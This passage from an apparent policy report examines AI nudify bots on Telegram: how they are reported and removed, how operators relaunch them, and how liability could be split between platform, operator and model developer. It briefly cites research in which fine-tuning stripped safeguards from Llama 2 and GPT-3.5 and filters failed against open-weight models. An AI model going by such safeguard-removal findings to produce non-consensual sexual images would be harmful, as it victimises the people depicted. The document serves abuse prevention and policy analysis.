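Sexual images of children need different treatment, because saving one can be a crime in the UK and many other countries, even for someone who means to report it. The investigator should send the address to a hotline such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. Jarvis describes a case from late 2025 in which someone tried to extort money from a British secondary school with AI-made sexual images of its pupils. The foundation classified 150 of the images as child sexual abuse material and stored their hashes so that platforms could recognise copies.

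In blackmail cases, it is usually better to tell the police before telling Telegram. The police may want the operator's records, and deleting the bot would warn the operator.

### Finding what else belongs to the operator

Jarvis recommends a single "evidence packet" that connects the bot to its backup website, channels, referral posts and payment prompts. If different people report these separately, the operator can lose one and use the others to replace it.

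A bot's description is a good place to start looking for its replacement. ISD found that descriptions often tell customers what to do if Telegram removes the bot, sometimes with links to backup bots or a website. An operator who wants customers to find the replacement has to say where it will be, and an investigator can read the same instructions.

Linked websites may lead to more sites. ISD surveyed 181 nudify domains and found that 80% hid the owner's identity in their registration records, so it compared technical details such as browser tab icons. At least 12 groups of domains had identical icons, and other groups shared a support email address or a server address.

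A shared support email is stronger evidence that sites are related than a shared icon or server address, because unrelated sites can use the same template or hosting company. ISD also found a site whose pricing page sent customers to another site, and some sites whose terms of service named the same company.

The packet should separate what the investigator saw from what they inferred. A company can check for itself that a bot sent the investigator to a particular website, but the claim that the same person runs both may need further evidence. The packet should also stay private, because publishing the names and links would advertise the service.

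### Reporting the bot to Telegram

The report should cover the bot itself as well as any picture. It should explain what the bot does, include its menu, and list any linked bots and channels. On Discord, a server's administrator can remove the bot from that server immediately, but only Discord can disable it everywhere.

The best evidence of how Telegram responds to reports comes from cybercrime channels rather than AI bots. For *DarkGram*, Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2024) emailed Telegram's abuse address about 339 established channels that shared stolen passwords, pirated films and software, hacking tools or ways to buy fake followers. They described each channel and summarized ten of its recent posts. They then used software to find newer channels, and reported 196 of these between late May and mid-August 2024.

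| Channels reported | Audience | Telegram removed |
|---|---|---|
| 339 established channels | At least 10,000 followers each | 64 (19%) |
| 196 newer channels | Median of 1,408 followers | 196 (100%) |
| 20 channels that the software had missed at first | Median of 8,125 followers | 14 (70%) |

The median response time for the 196 newer channels was four days. The researchers conclude that Telegram is more reluctant to remove popular, established channels, so it helps to report a channel early.

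But size can't be the whole explanation. Among the established channels, the 36 with pirated films and television had the largest audiences, yet Telegram removed 33 of them. It removed only two of the 42 that offered hacking tools and apparently none of the 69 that shared stolen passwords. Saha Roy and colleagues suggest that film and television companies had put pressure on Telegram. Another difference is that the reports about the newer channels included screenshots of the posts.

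If Telegram does remove new accounts more readily, the best time to report a nudify bot is just after it relaunches, when it has few users. But reporting may not work against nudify bots even if it works against password thieves. Of the 36 nudify bots that Digitalt Ansvar reported in 2026, only six disappeared.

Press attention seems to help. ISD cites a 2024 WIRED investigation that found Telegram appeared to remove nudify bots only after journalists had alerted it. Telegram's response to the researchers' emails shows that press alerts aren't the only thing it acts on, but the pattern has continued. Telegram removed the sexual-video bot in 404 Media's article after the reporter supplied its name. Journalists can alert Telegram to a few conspicuous bots, but not to every bot that a victim finds. ISD also notes that new bots quickly replaced the ones that Telegram removed.

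South Korean authorities had more leverage over Telegram than a newspaper. In September 2024, during a national outcry over sexual deepfakes, police opened an inquiry into whether Telegram had abetted deepfake crimes and began investigating eight bots that made such images. Korea's internet regulator said Telegram had deleted 25 videos at its request, apologised and given it a direct email address for future requests. Telegram later gave Korean police information that helped them arrest the leader of a sexual exploitation ring. Jarvis cites reports that Telegram cooperated only after public pressure.

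The cooperation with police may matter more than the 25 deletions, because an operator who loses a bot can start another the same day, but probably not while under arrest. Most victims, though, cannot bring a national police force into the negotiations.

### Approaching the other companies

A backup website needs a registrar, which sells the domain name, and a host, which runs the site. It often also uses a delivery network, which passes pages to visitors and hides the host's address. ISD found that 104 of the 181 nudify sites used the delivery network Cloudflare, and that 65 bought their domains through the registrar Namecheap. ISD stresses that nothing suggests these companies know what their customers are doing.

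The domain registrar may be the most useful company to contact about a bot. CIR saw bots directing customers to permanent web addresses, which stop working if the registrar suspends the domain. If only the content delivery network acts, the operator still has the site's files and can connect them to another network. ISD expects a few large providers could disrupt much of the trade, but warns that they would have to coordinate because operators can move quickly.

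Payment companies need the wording of the invoice, the wallet address and the name of the support account. Jarvis argues that this information outlasts a bot's name, because operators often reuse the same bundles and refund terms after a relaunch. Telegram also handles payments, in Stars, so the report should include a request that it withhold the Stars in the bot's balance before the operator cashes them in.

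Losing ordinary payment services doesn't always stop a large operator. ISD examined a website with more than a million estimated visitors a month that accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. The site also used "dealers", who took customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut and passed it on. It recruited them through a public Google form that promised $1,000 to $5,000 a month. This arrangement is harder to shut down than a single merchant account, but it gives an investigator more companies to approach, including Google.

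An investigator can also make it harder for operators to pay their affiliates, who promote a site for a share of the revenue they bring in. One website claimed to have paid its affiliates more than $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, they brought in at least $6.5 million. Another site tracked its affiliates with ordinary commercial software, and the software's maker could close the site's account.

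#### App stores

Apple and Google can remove a nudify app from their app stores, but all they can do about a Telegram bot is threaten to remove Telegram itself, which is a drastic response to one bot.

Apple removed Telegram from its App Store in August 2026, then restored it within hours. *Telegram CEO Hits Out at 'Takedown Extortionist'* (2026), an article by the news agency ANI, reports Pavel Durov's explanation. Durov said that an extortionist who demands money from group owners to leave their groups alone had added illegal material altered with AI to an old message in an active group. Other members were unlikely to notice the edit, so nobody reported it to Telegram. The extortionist then reported it directly to Apple, which removed the app without contacting Telegram first.

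The article contains no response from Apple, and Durov has an obvious interest in blaming someone else. But the trick he describes is plausible, and a rival could use it against an innocent bot or channel. A company that receives a report should check whether the bot itself offers the illegal service, because that is much harder to fake than a single message. An investigator can help by sending the bot's menu and several dated examples.

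Durov also said that illegal pornography in Telegram's public groups was "not a systemic problem". Even if that is true, it doesn't cover nudify bots, which usually deliver their pictures in private chats.

#### The supplier of the model

An upstream provider can cut off the operator's API access, and the developer of a commercial model can search its logs if it receives a sample of the output. Investigators who don't make images themselves may have to get a sample from a victim or the police.

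There are fewer options when a bot runs on an open-weight model. Pressure on the site that hosts the model can help, but only to a point. In 2025, Civitai banned models of real people and, according to 404 Media, told users that it needed the change to continue talks with payment companies. Payment services can therefore influence what a model host allows, even though they never see the models.

Users reuploaded about 5,000 models to Hugging Face, which is roughly 15% of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Most of the collection apparently did not reappear on Hugging Face, though other archives kept copies of many models. The ban probably made it harder to find a model of a particular actress, but it would have had little effect on a typical nudify bot, which doesn't need a separate model for each victim.

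### Taking the operator to court

A court can order companies to act when they have ignored requests, but somebody has to find the operator, or at least a company within the court's jurisdiction. Microsoft, for example, got a court's permission to seize a website that sellers of stolen AI access relied on.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudify websites. Chiu's office said that people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. By June 2025 the office reported that ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, and that one company had settled.

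This was a success against those sites, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the trade as a whole. The 16 sites had received about 33 million visits a month. ISD estimates that the ten most popular nudify sites received about 54 million a month between December 2025 and February 2026 (161 million in total). The two figures may come from different measuring methods, so the exact increase is uncertain. Sites that blocked only visitors from California also remained available to everyone else.

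In October 2025, a teenager filed a suit in New Jersey against ClothOff, a nudify service, over a fake nude that a classmate had allegedly made from a photo taken when she was 14. Her lawyers, who include members of a Yale Law School clinic, say that a company in the British Virgin Islands owns ClothOff and that people in Belarus run it. The suit also names Telegram, where bots had given people access to ClothOff, but only as a "nominal defendant". This means that she includes Telegram so that a court order can bind it, and does not accuse it of causing the harm.

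Her lawyers were still trying to deliver the court papers to the operators in January 2026, three months after filing. Such delays are likely to be common, since none of the 14 companies that ISD identified behind nudify sites was registered solely in one country with transparent ownership. One popular service had a company in England, at an address that included a private home in Norwich, and another in Belize, while its terms of service were governed by Estonian law. One company took customers' money and a different one provided the service.

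A lawsuit is a poor way to remove a bot quickly. It is more useful for getting records, freezing money or obtaining an order against a company that has refused to help.

### Acting on everything at once

The usual reason for reporting every part of the service on the same day is that any part left running helps the operator replace the others. If the bot is removed on Monday but the website stays up until Friday, the operator has four days to use the website to send customers to a new bot. If the registrar suspends the domain first, the operator can announce a new one through the bot.

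Saha Roy and colleagues provide some support for this. Of the 64 established channels that Telegram removed, 52 had posted links to alternative channels. A median of 43.8% of the followers moved to the new channels within a week. Telegram could have used those links to find the alternatives and remove them along with the original channels, before the followers arrived.

The researchers also report higher rates of movement for channels with hacking tools (65.3%) and stolen passwords (51.7%). These figures deserve less weight because Telegram removed only two of the hacking channels and, going by the paper's breakdown of removals, none of the password channels.

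Tsuchiya and colleagues also suggest that when Telegram flags one bot, it could freeze the others created by the same account. They suggest lowering the default limit too, which is currently 20 bots per account. Telegram could apply a freeze without outside help, but it would need a quick appeal process, since the same account might also run a harmless bot. An operator could respond by using several accounts, though each new account would take some effort.

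Coordinating reports takes time, however, and a bot can make many pictures while an investigator looks for its registrar. No study seems to have compared simultaneous reports with reports sent one after another, so the argument for waiting to send them together is based mainly on how operators recover. It is reasonable to spend a day or two preparing the packet, but not a month, and nobody should delay a report about a picture that is already spreading.

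### How a bot comes back

The easiest sign to spot is a number in the name, as with the consecutively numbered bots that CIR found. An investigator who finds a bot numbered 36 has reason to check for number 37 next. The number doesn't prove that 35 earlier bots were removed, because the operator may have run several at once or started at 30.

Sometimes the replacement bot has a completely different name, and the old bot's website links to it. CIR found websites that appeared to send visitors to a replacement when a bot was unavailable. Groups can reopen within hours, because an administrator only has to create a new group and post the link where members will see it. ISD found that articles listing the "best" undressing bots were often updated as bots disappeared, so customers who had lost every link could start again from a search engine.

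A bot can also keep working after its website is blocked. CIR found that customers in the UK could still use many bots whose linked websites they could no longer open normally. A VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, restored access to the website in every case CIR tested. Most nudify sites seem to be accessible from the UK anyway, as ISD could open 163 of its 181 sites from there in April 2026.

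#### What 21 days and 1,074 copies can show

Tsuchiya and colleagues measured each bot's duration as the number of days between the first and last messages that mentioned it, leaving out bots with only one mention. The median was 21 days and the mean was 178. The median is therefore not a measure of how long Telegram takes to remove a bot.

The figure cannot show how quickly Telegram removes bots, because the researchers kept only bots that still existed when they checked. A bot may also keep working long after people stop posting its link. The median also covers bots of every kind, and their typical durations ranged from nine days for finance bots to 140 days for utility bots.

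The team also found 1,074 bots whose descriptions exactly matched at least one other bot's. One developer had apparently reused a bot 30 times. About 36% of the 1,074 had a username that differed by only one or two characters from that of a bot with the same description, as numbered replacements would.

The 1,074 bots, 43% of which were finance bots, were not necessarily all replacements. The count includes the originals, some copies may have run at the same time, and unrelated operators can copy a description along with public code. The count could also miss relaunched bots. If Telegram deleted a bot before the team checked it, its replacement would have had no match in the data. Operators can also rewrite a bot's description, and more than a third of all the bots had no description.

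### Other ways to reach the same service

Someone who loses a bot may not need a replacement on Telegram. Of the 161 million visits that ISD counted to the ten largest nudify sites, only about 248,000 (roughly 0.15%) came from Telegram. The true share may be higher, because a link opened from an app can look like a direct visit, but these sites clearly have other ways to find customers.

WIRED's November 2026 investigation of more than 400 disguised apps and domains shows how an operator can use app stores much as it would use disposable bots. According to Bot Mutiny, the apps began appearing in late 2025, and at one point the network was registering about 30 app websites a week. In September 2026, 27 of the apps were on Google's Play Store, with more than 350,000 downloads between them. Many were rated suitable for all ages.

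Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED asked about them, and Google had already removed most of those in its store. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) quotes a statement from Apple, which said that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them but that their developers later "changed the website the app pulls its content from". A review before publication cannot catch later changes, so a store has to test apps again once they are public. It should also open them the way customers do, because clicking an explicit advertisement appeared to be one trigger for the hidden version.

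Meta's experience shows why banning a company by name achieves little. Meta said it had barred KeLing Technology Limited, the Hong Kong company that appeared to be behind the network, from advertising in 2025. But a researcher at AI Forensics linked tens of thousands of explicit deepfake advertisements to the network from the start of 2026, and said the operator had used fake payer names. WIRED then gave Meta a list of the network's domains, which connected accounts that the company's name had not. Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and stopped 209 apps from advertising, but similar advertisements and apps were still appearing as WIRED finished its report.

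Keyword searches would have missed much of this. In March 2026, ISD found numerous nudify apps in both stores by searching for common terms. The same searches found none in June, which was progress against apps that advertised openly. But registrations of the disguised apps had surged that spring, so the lack of results did not mean that the service had gone.

Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swap apps marketed as playful photo editors. They could make fake nudes with 109 of them, and another 16 refused only some attempts. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* counts 483 million downloads of the nudify apps it identified, 31 of which were rated suitable for minors. That count gives some idea of how many people already have a suitable app on their phone, but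 not of how many have made a nude picture.

Nobody appears to have measured how many customers of a deleted bot switch to an app or a website. Some probably give up, especially if they were only curious or had been using free credit. Removing a bot can therefore reduce abuse even when alternatives exist.

### Measuring whether a removal worked

If a bot runs for 21 days before Telegram removes it and a replacement appears two days later, the service is offline for 2 of every 23 days, or about 9% of the time. In a year, Telegram could report 16 removals while customers could still order pictures on about 333 days.

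The 21-day figure is an assumption, not an estimate of how long nudify bots last. The table shows what happens when Telegram acts faster or the operator takes longer to return.

| Days online before removal | Days until the replacement | Share of time offline | Removals in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 9% | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 33% | 61 |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 122 |
| 21 | 14 | 40% | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 78% | 20 |

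Making the operator wait two weeks instead of two days cuts removals from 16 to 10 but keeps the service offline more than four times as long. A platform that reported only removals would appear to be doing worse with the longer wait.

Repeated removals could shrink a service even if it is never offline for long, because the operator may lose customers with each move. Time offline doesn't measure that loss. If 43.8% followed each time, as with the followers of the cybercrime channels, 1,000 customers would fall to 438 after one removal, 192 after two and 84 after three. Bot customers may behave differently, some may return after the first week, and referral rewards bring in new ones.

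Better measures would follow the service rather than the username.

| Measure | Who has the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a valid report to removal | The person who reported it, and the platform | Does not cover replacements |
| Share of the next 90 days on which customers could use the service | Anyone who keeps checking | Misses replacements open only by invitation |
| Share of the old bot's users who open the replacement within a week | The platform | Requires evidence that the two bots belong together |
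| Money paid to the operator after the first valid report | The platform and payment companies | Misses most cryptocurrency |
| Share of removals that an appeal reverses | The platform | Operators of innocent bots may not appeal |

The last measure would guard against false reports like the one Durov described. Without it, a platform could improve all its other figures by deleting every bot that anybody complained about.

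To calculate the 90-day figure, an investigator could check daily for the first week, when a replacement is most likely to draw customers, and then weekly. Each check should cover the old username, the next number in the series, the backup website and any surviving channels. The investigator can compare the menu and payment details with the saved evidence. They could also check from a second country, because Telegram can hide a channel in one country and leave it available in others.

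A report on a replacement bot should refer to the earlier report and include the matching details, so that Telegram can treat both as the same case. CIR and Digitalt Ansvar could start measuring this way with the bots they have already found.

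## Dividing responsibility between platform, operator and developer

Operators of nudify bots deserve most of the blame, because they chose to sell the pictures and can stop at any time. But they are also among the hardest people in the chain to find. If only they faced legal action, most victims would get no compensation and replacement bots would keep appearing. It is harder to decide how much responsibility Telegram and the model's developer should bear.

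Mozilla's *Civil Liability Along the AI Value Chain* (2025) calls the difficulty of dividing responsibility among several parties AI's "problem of many hands". The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but has since withdrawn it, which leaves much of the issue to the national laws of the EU's 27 member states.

### What should count

Product liability law has long dealt with harm from products that several companies helped make, such as a car crash caused by brakes the carmaker bought from another firm. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (Botero Arcila, 2025) draws on the rules for component suppliers. It argues that courts should consider how much expertise each company had, whether it should have foreseen the use, and how far it took part in the harm. Courts should also consider at what stage a safety measure would have been most efficient.

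Economists put more weight on the cost of prevention. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators* explains that the law sometimes holds an intermediary responsible for other people's wrongs when the intermediary is the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If Telegram can recognise a nudify bot from its menu in a minute, while a victim would need months to find the operator, this test favours placing a duty on Telegram.

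Profit affects what a company will do voluntarily. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that platforms can earn money from bad actors, who are often unable to pay for the damage they do. A platform has even less reason to protect bystanders, such as a woman shown in a fake nude who may never have used Telegram, because it doesn't lose a customer when one gets hurt.

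In the mathematical model in *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025), the platform does not need to be liable as well if harmful firms can pay for all the damage they cause. If they can't, making the platform pay the remainder gives it a reason to check the firms and block the harmful ones.

Suppose a fake nude costs the victim $10,000 in lost work and treatment, the operator can pay only $500, and the platform must pay the remaining $9,500. If one picture in 1,000 leads to a successful claim, the platform's expected cost is $9.50 per picture. Telegram withholds about 20 cents from a picture priced at 100 Stars if the operator has turned on topics, so it would lose an average of about $9.30 on each picture such a bot sold.

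Two other criteria are how much a measure would harm lawful users and whether someone could undo or evade it. Deleting one nudify bot doesn't affect people who use translation bots, but the operator can replace it. Withdrawing an image model would affect everyone who uses it to draw landscapes, and people could still use the copies they had already downloaded.

### One bot, three sources of pictures

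A Telegram bot could change the source of its pictures while keeping the same menu, prices and customers. The operator would be responsible whichever source it used, but the other parties' responsibility would depend on the source.

| Criterion | Altered open-weight model | Resold upstream service | Misused commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows, besides the operator | Whoever altered the model to undress people | The provider, if it offers undressing | The developer, once it checks its records |
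| Who can stop the pictures now | Whoever runs the server; Telegram can stop delivery | The provider, for all its bots at once | The developer |
| Who can prevent them most cheaply | The developer before release, Telegram afterwards | The provider | The developer |
| Who profits, besides the operator | Telegram, if it keeps a share | The provider, and perhaps Telegram | The developer, if the operator pays for access |
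| Harm to lawful users | Small if Telegram deletes the bot | Small if the provider drops one customer | Small if the developer closes one account |
| How the operator could recover | Use the same model in a new bot | Find another provider | Open a new account or find a new gap |

If the operator runs an altered open-weight model, the model's original developer cannot see the bot's requests or stop the bot. Any duty on the developer therefore has to apply before release, and the developer should in fairness be judged by what it could have foreseen then.

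According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the largest open-weight models take so much expertise to run that mainly well-resourced criminals could misuse them. Many image models don't have this barrier because they run on a good home computer.

The person who altered the model has a weaker excuse than its original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that people who can change a model's weights may be better placed to spot the risks of their own changes. Someone who trains a variant to undress strangers in photos knows how it will be used. But many uploaders are hobbyists, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that liability encourages commercial companies to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. In practice, Telegram may be the only identifiable company that can quickly cut off customers' access to such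 a bot.

An upstream provider that offers a service for undressing people in photos should share responsibility with the operator, because it knows what it is selling and earns money from each picture. It can also cut off every bot it supplies at once, while Telegram would have to find them one by one. A provider of general image editing has a better excuse at first, but not once it can see from its records that a customer is turning thousands of ordinary photos into nudes.

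The developer of a hosted commercial model hasn't agreed to the misuse, but it can see the requests and close the account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer can also patch or withdraw the model, which doesn't work once weights have spread. It is therefore reasonable to expect a hosted model's developer to monitor for misuse as long as it sells access.

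*The Open-Weight Paradox* questions how much this difference matters. It cites research in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose developer, OpenAI, sold fine-tuning as a service. This is a good argument for safeguards on both kinds of model. But OpenAI could delete the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, which stayed on its computers, while nobody can delete every altered copy of Llama 2.

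A company can also have control and fail to use it well. Grok's developer and the platform X belong to the same business, so it didn't need an outside operator's cooperation to act when people used Grok to digitally undress women on X. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image feature to paying subscribers, but Ding and colleagues cite reporting that free users could still reach it through Grok's website and app.

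The abuse continued on X itself. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March in which Grok had produced an image. It estimates that about 3% resulted in a sexualised image of a real person made without consent, under a broad definition that includes some pictures in revealing clothes. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets. A developer that can cut off misuse should have a duty to do so, because it may not act without one.

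#### Bots that help with fraud

The criteria give a less clear answer for fraud. A menu that offers to undress people shows what the bot is for, but either a shop or a scammer could use a bot that writes persuasive emails. A strict duty on Telegram or the developer would therefore affect many more lawful users. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends that regulators focus on how people deploy AI in particular settings and avoid excessive burdens on developers of the underlying models.

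That approach suits an email-writing bot whose output is harmless until someone uses it to deceive. It is less convincing for a bot that advertises stolen accounts or fake passports, since Telegram can recognise those offers as easily as offers of undressing.

### The case for duties on the platform

Telegram can look for abusive bots by checking bots' menus, without examining everything its users send. Tsuchiya and colleagues found about three public channels and groups for every bot, though the true ratio may differ because they found both mainly by following links. Reading every message in those channels and groups would take far more work than checking the menus.

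The researchers suggest that Telegram and the police could disrupt illegal trade by targeting bots. They recommend examining each bot's commands and messages, concentrating on particular languages, grouping similar bots, and following links to related channels. Telegram is well placed to do all of this, whereas the researchers, working from outside, got lists of commands from only 9,197 bots.

Legal pressure also seems to change how platforms behave. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which X removed nothing in response to reports of non-consensual sexual images over three weeks, but removed content quickly after copyright complaints. American copyright law makes a platform's immunity depend on removing what rights holders report. At the time of the audit, no federal law required X to remove reported fake nudes. The difference suggests that X could remove such pictures quickly when it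 had a legal reason to.

Telegram's share of the money strengthens the case for holding it responsible, though nobody knows how large that share is. A platform that takes a percentage of sales has a weaker claim to being a neutral carrier than one that only delivers messages. If a bot accepts only cryptocurrency, Telegram may earn almost nothing from it, but it can still read the bot's menu just as easily.

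### The case against, and what a reasonable duty would look like

One objection is that a frightened platform will delete too much. In the earlier example, Telegram earned about 20 cents from a picture and faced an expected cost of $9.50 if the bot was abusive. With those numbers, it would pay Telegram to delete any photo bot that had more than about a 2% chance of being a nudify bot:

0.20 ÷ 9.50 ≈ 0.02

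Up to 98 of every 100 bots deleted on that basis could be false positives. These mistakes would deprive users of useful tools but barely affect Telegram.

The danger is much smaller if Telegram is liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A platform that checked a bot properly and made an honest mistake would owe nothing, so it would have no reason to delete bots on a 2% suspicion. Spier and Van Loo say lawmakers should weigh these chilling effects among other factors, but they conclude that economics doesn't justify giving platforms broad protection from liability.

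Automated checks would still produce false alarms. Suppose that 150 of the 32,071 bots that Tsuchiya and colleagues found make sexual fakes, and that Telegram's software catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 135 bots and wrongly flag about 319, so about 70% of the flags would be wrong. Telegram couldn't responsibly delete all the flagged bots automatically, but at five minutes each, one person could review all 454 in about 38 hours. Telegram has more bots than this sample, and operators would adapt, so the real workload would be larger, but it still seems modest for a company with a billion users.

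Durov's complaint about surveillance is a fair objection to scanning private chats, but it doesn't apply to reading a bot's menu, which any stranger can see. A photo that someone sends to a bot, however, may be private correspondence. Telegram could review menus, act on reports and look for relaunched bots without scanning all its users' chats. AI Forensics and the other signatories of its open letter ask lawmakers to define the semi-public spaces where such duties should apply.

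If Telegram checked only menus, it would miss a nudify bot that its operator presents as a photo editor. Telegram could test suspicious bots as a customer would, but a tester would have to upload a picture, which researchers avoided because of the problems it creates. A credible report from a victim or investigator would often be a better reason to look further.

Telegram can't switch off a model on somebody else's server, which limits what a platform duty can achieve. There is still a reason to impose one, because the bot makes the model easy to use. Similarly, a pharmacy can't legally sell pills from an illegal drug factory, even though it has no power to close the factory.

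### The case for duties on the model's developer

A precaution that a developer takes before releasing a model can affect every bot that later uses the model. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Video Deepfake Abuse* by comparing three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the 1.x models on internet pictures that included pornography, then filtered out adult content for Stable Diffusion 2.0. It seems to have included such material again in the next generation, SDXL, although SDXL's technical report doesn't specify whether it did.

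The researchers counted variants on Civitai tagged "not safe for work". The ratio in the table compares these with the other variants of the same generation. The last column is an estimate calculated from the other two.

| Generation | Tagged variants | Ratio of tagged to other variants | Other variants (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
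| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Sexual variants fell from 37,075 for 1.x to 186 for 2.x, but most of the fall came from users abandoning the model altogether. People also made about 80 times fewer harmless variants of 2.x than of 1.x. Relative to harmless variants, sexual ones became about two and a half times less common. That is still a useful reduction, though changes other than filtering may explain part of it.

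Users' complaints suggest that the filter was one reason they left. If so, a careful developer lost users to less careful developers and to its own older model. This is an argument for a legal duty that applies to all developers, because those that are cautious voluntarily can lose business.

Few developers seem to be taking voluntary precautions against their models producing sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of ten popular open-weight video models. Only Wan's report mentioned filtering sexual material out of the training data, and only in one sentence. Only Nvidia's Cosmos report described tests for sexual content. None mentioned testing whether further training would make the model produce such content, or releasing the model in stages. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the CogVideoX team, which said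 it had filtered data and run tests but gave no details. The other developers may have taken precautions without publishing them.

Half of the licences prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery, which takes a developer very little effort. Stable Video Diffusion had one of these licences and still accounted for almost 46% of the search results for the ten models in three sexual Reddit communities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that such terms offer little practical security once weights are public, citing reports that military users had ignored the terms of Meta's licence.

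Documentation has the same weakness. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards, the information pages that accompany most models, can't settle who is responsible for what. It recommends that developers combine them with usage policies and licences, but an anonymous operator can ignore all three.

### The limits of what developers can prevent

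The most obvious objection to filtering training data is that other people can restore what the developer removed. Wan's developers filtered their training data, but Wan was still the most common source of the sexual videos that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a different filter, one for pictures of children. It gave limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones, and it made the models worse at some harmless pictures.

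These results rule out treating a filter as proof of safety, but filtering nudity can still reduce abuse by making it more work. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined people could still find the works. The comparison fits individual users, many of them teenagers, better than it fits operators, because only one person has to get past the safeguard for all of a bot's customers to avoid that work.

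Researchers are working on models that resist harmful retraining. In one test that Kamachee and colleagues cite, a method resisted up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones. Until such methods are reliable, developers can promise to make misuse harder but not to prevent it.

Open release also has benefits that a strict duty could destroy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of minority-language speakers, who can adapt an open-weight model that a large company has no commercial reason to translate. More outsiders can also examine an open model and find its flaws. Kamachee and colleagues accept that open-weight models have important benefits and don't propose to ban them.

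In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers, partly because it lets courts weigh these wider benefits. But the threat of lawsuits can discourage a company from looking for risks, since its own findings may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks liability alone is not enough, and wants a public body or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

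For image models, a reasonable duty would be to filter the training data, test whether the model can undress people in images before and after modest retraining, and publish the results. A large company could also offer the model through an API first and fix any problems before releasing the weights. This would be harder for a university team, so the duty should depend on a developer's resources as well as the model's abilities. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* suggests a legal safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for developers who follow good practice. That would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, provided that qualifying required more than a brief statement in a technical report.

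The EU's safeguards test could lead to something similar. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann propose exempting systems from a ban if users can bypass their safeguards only with considerable effort. This protects careful developers, but courts would have to decide how much effort is considerable when one person bypasses the safeguards and publishes the result for everyone else.

Even if every new image model were impossible to misuse, an operator could keep using an older one such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Newer models are still worth protecting against misuse because they make more convincing pictures and now videos. But a duty on developers would mostly limit how much worse the bots become. It would do little for people whom existing bots are harming now, who need action from Telegram, upstream providers and the police.

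### Do separate measures only move the problem?

Ding and colleagues think dividing the problem between companies has led to "whack-a-mole", in which one image, model or app disappears and another takes its place. They instead start by mapping the 11 kinds of technology involved, grouped by what each contributes.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps, bots and websites through which people use them |
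| Distribution | Platforms and other channels that carry the images |
| Spread and discovery | Communities that teach people to make fakes, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host code and models; cloud, domain and sign-in services |
| Payment | Card companies, cryptocurrencies and other payment services |

Telegram can fill several roles at once. It delivers AI-generated pictures, hosts groups where people learn to make them, and handles some of the payments. A single duty to remove reported pictures therefore covers only part of what Telegram does.

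Ding and colleagues also read 63 laws from 44 US states and found that only five (7.9%) explicitly targeted technology companies. The rest mostly punish people who make, request or share the images. California and New York regulate the platforms or websites that carry the images, while Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas address the technology that makes them. The researchers discuss Minnesota's nudification ban separately. The count may be slightly low, because it omits a California law that MultiState reports against operators of nudification services.

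Laws with the same target can cover very different developers depending on their wording. Tennessee's law covers tools *designed* to make illegal images, so it could apply to a nudify bot that nobody has used yet. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue a developer whose technology someone *used* to make such images, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. The Arkansas law is therefore more likely to affect the developer of a general image model.

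These gaps exist, but they don't prove that separate measures only move the abuse elsewhere. Ding and colleagues describe the present situation as whack-a-mole and leave the "ripple effects" of particular measures to future research. Their examples include Reddit's 2018 ban on its "deepfakes" community, after which many members moved to MrDeepFakes. Such examples show that some people move after a ban, but they don't show how many give up.

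*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best test so far. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later MrDeepFakes closed after losing a critical service provider. The study compared activity before and after these events on 4chan and two unnamed sites, all of which also host sexual fakes.

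To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they combined other pornographic sections of each site into a mixture that had closely followed the fakes section before April. They then measured how far the fakes section moved away from that mixture over the next 23 weeks.

| Site and section | Average change in posts per week | Larger than in every comparison section? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | +737 | Yes |
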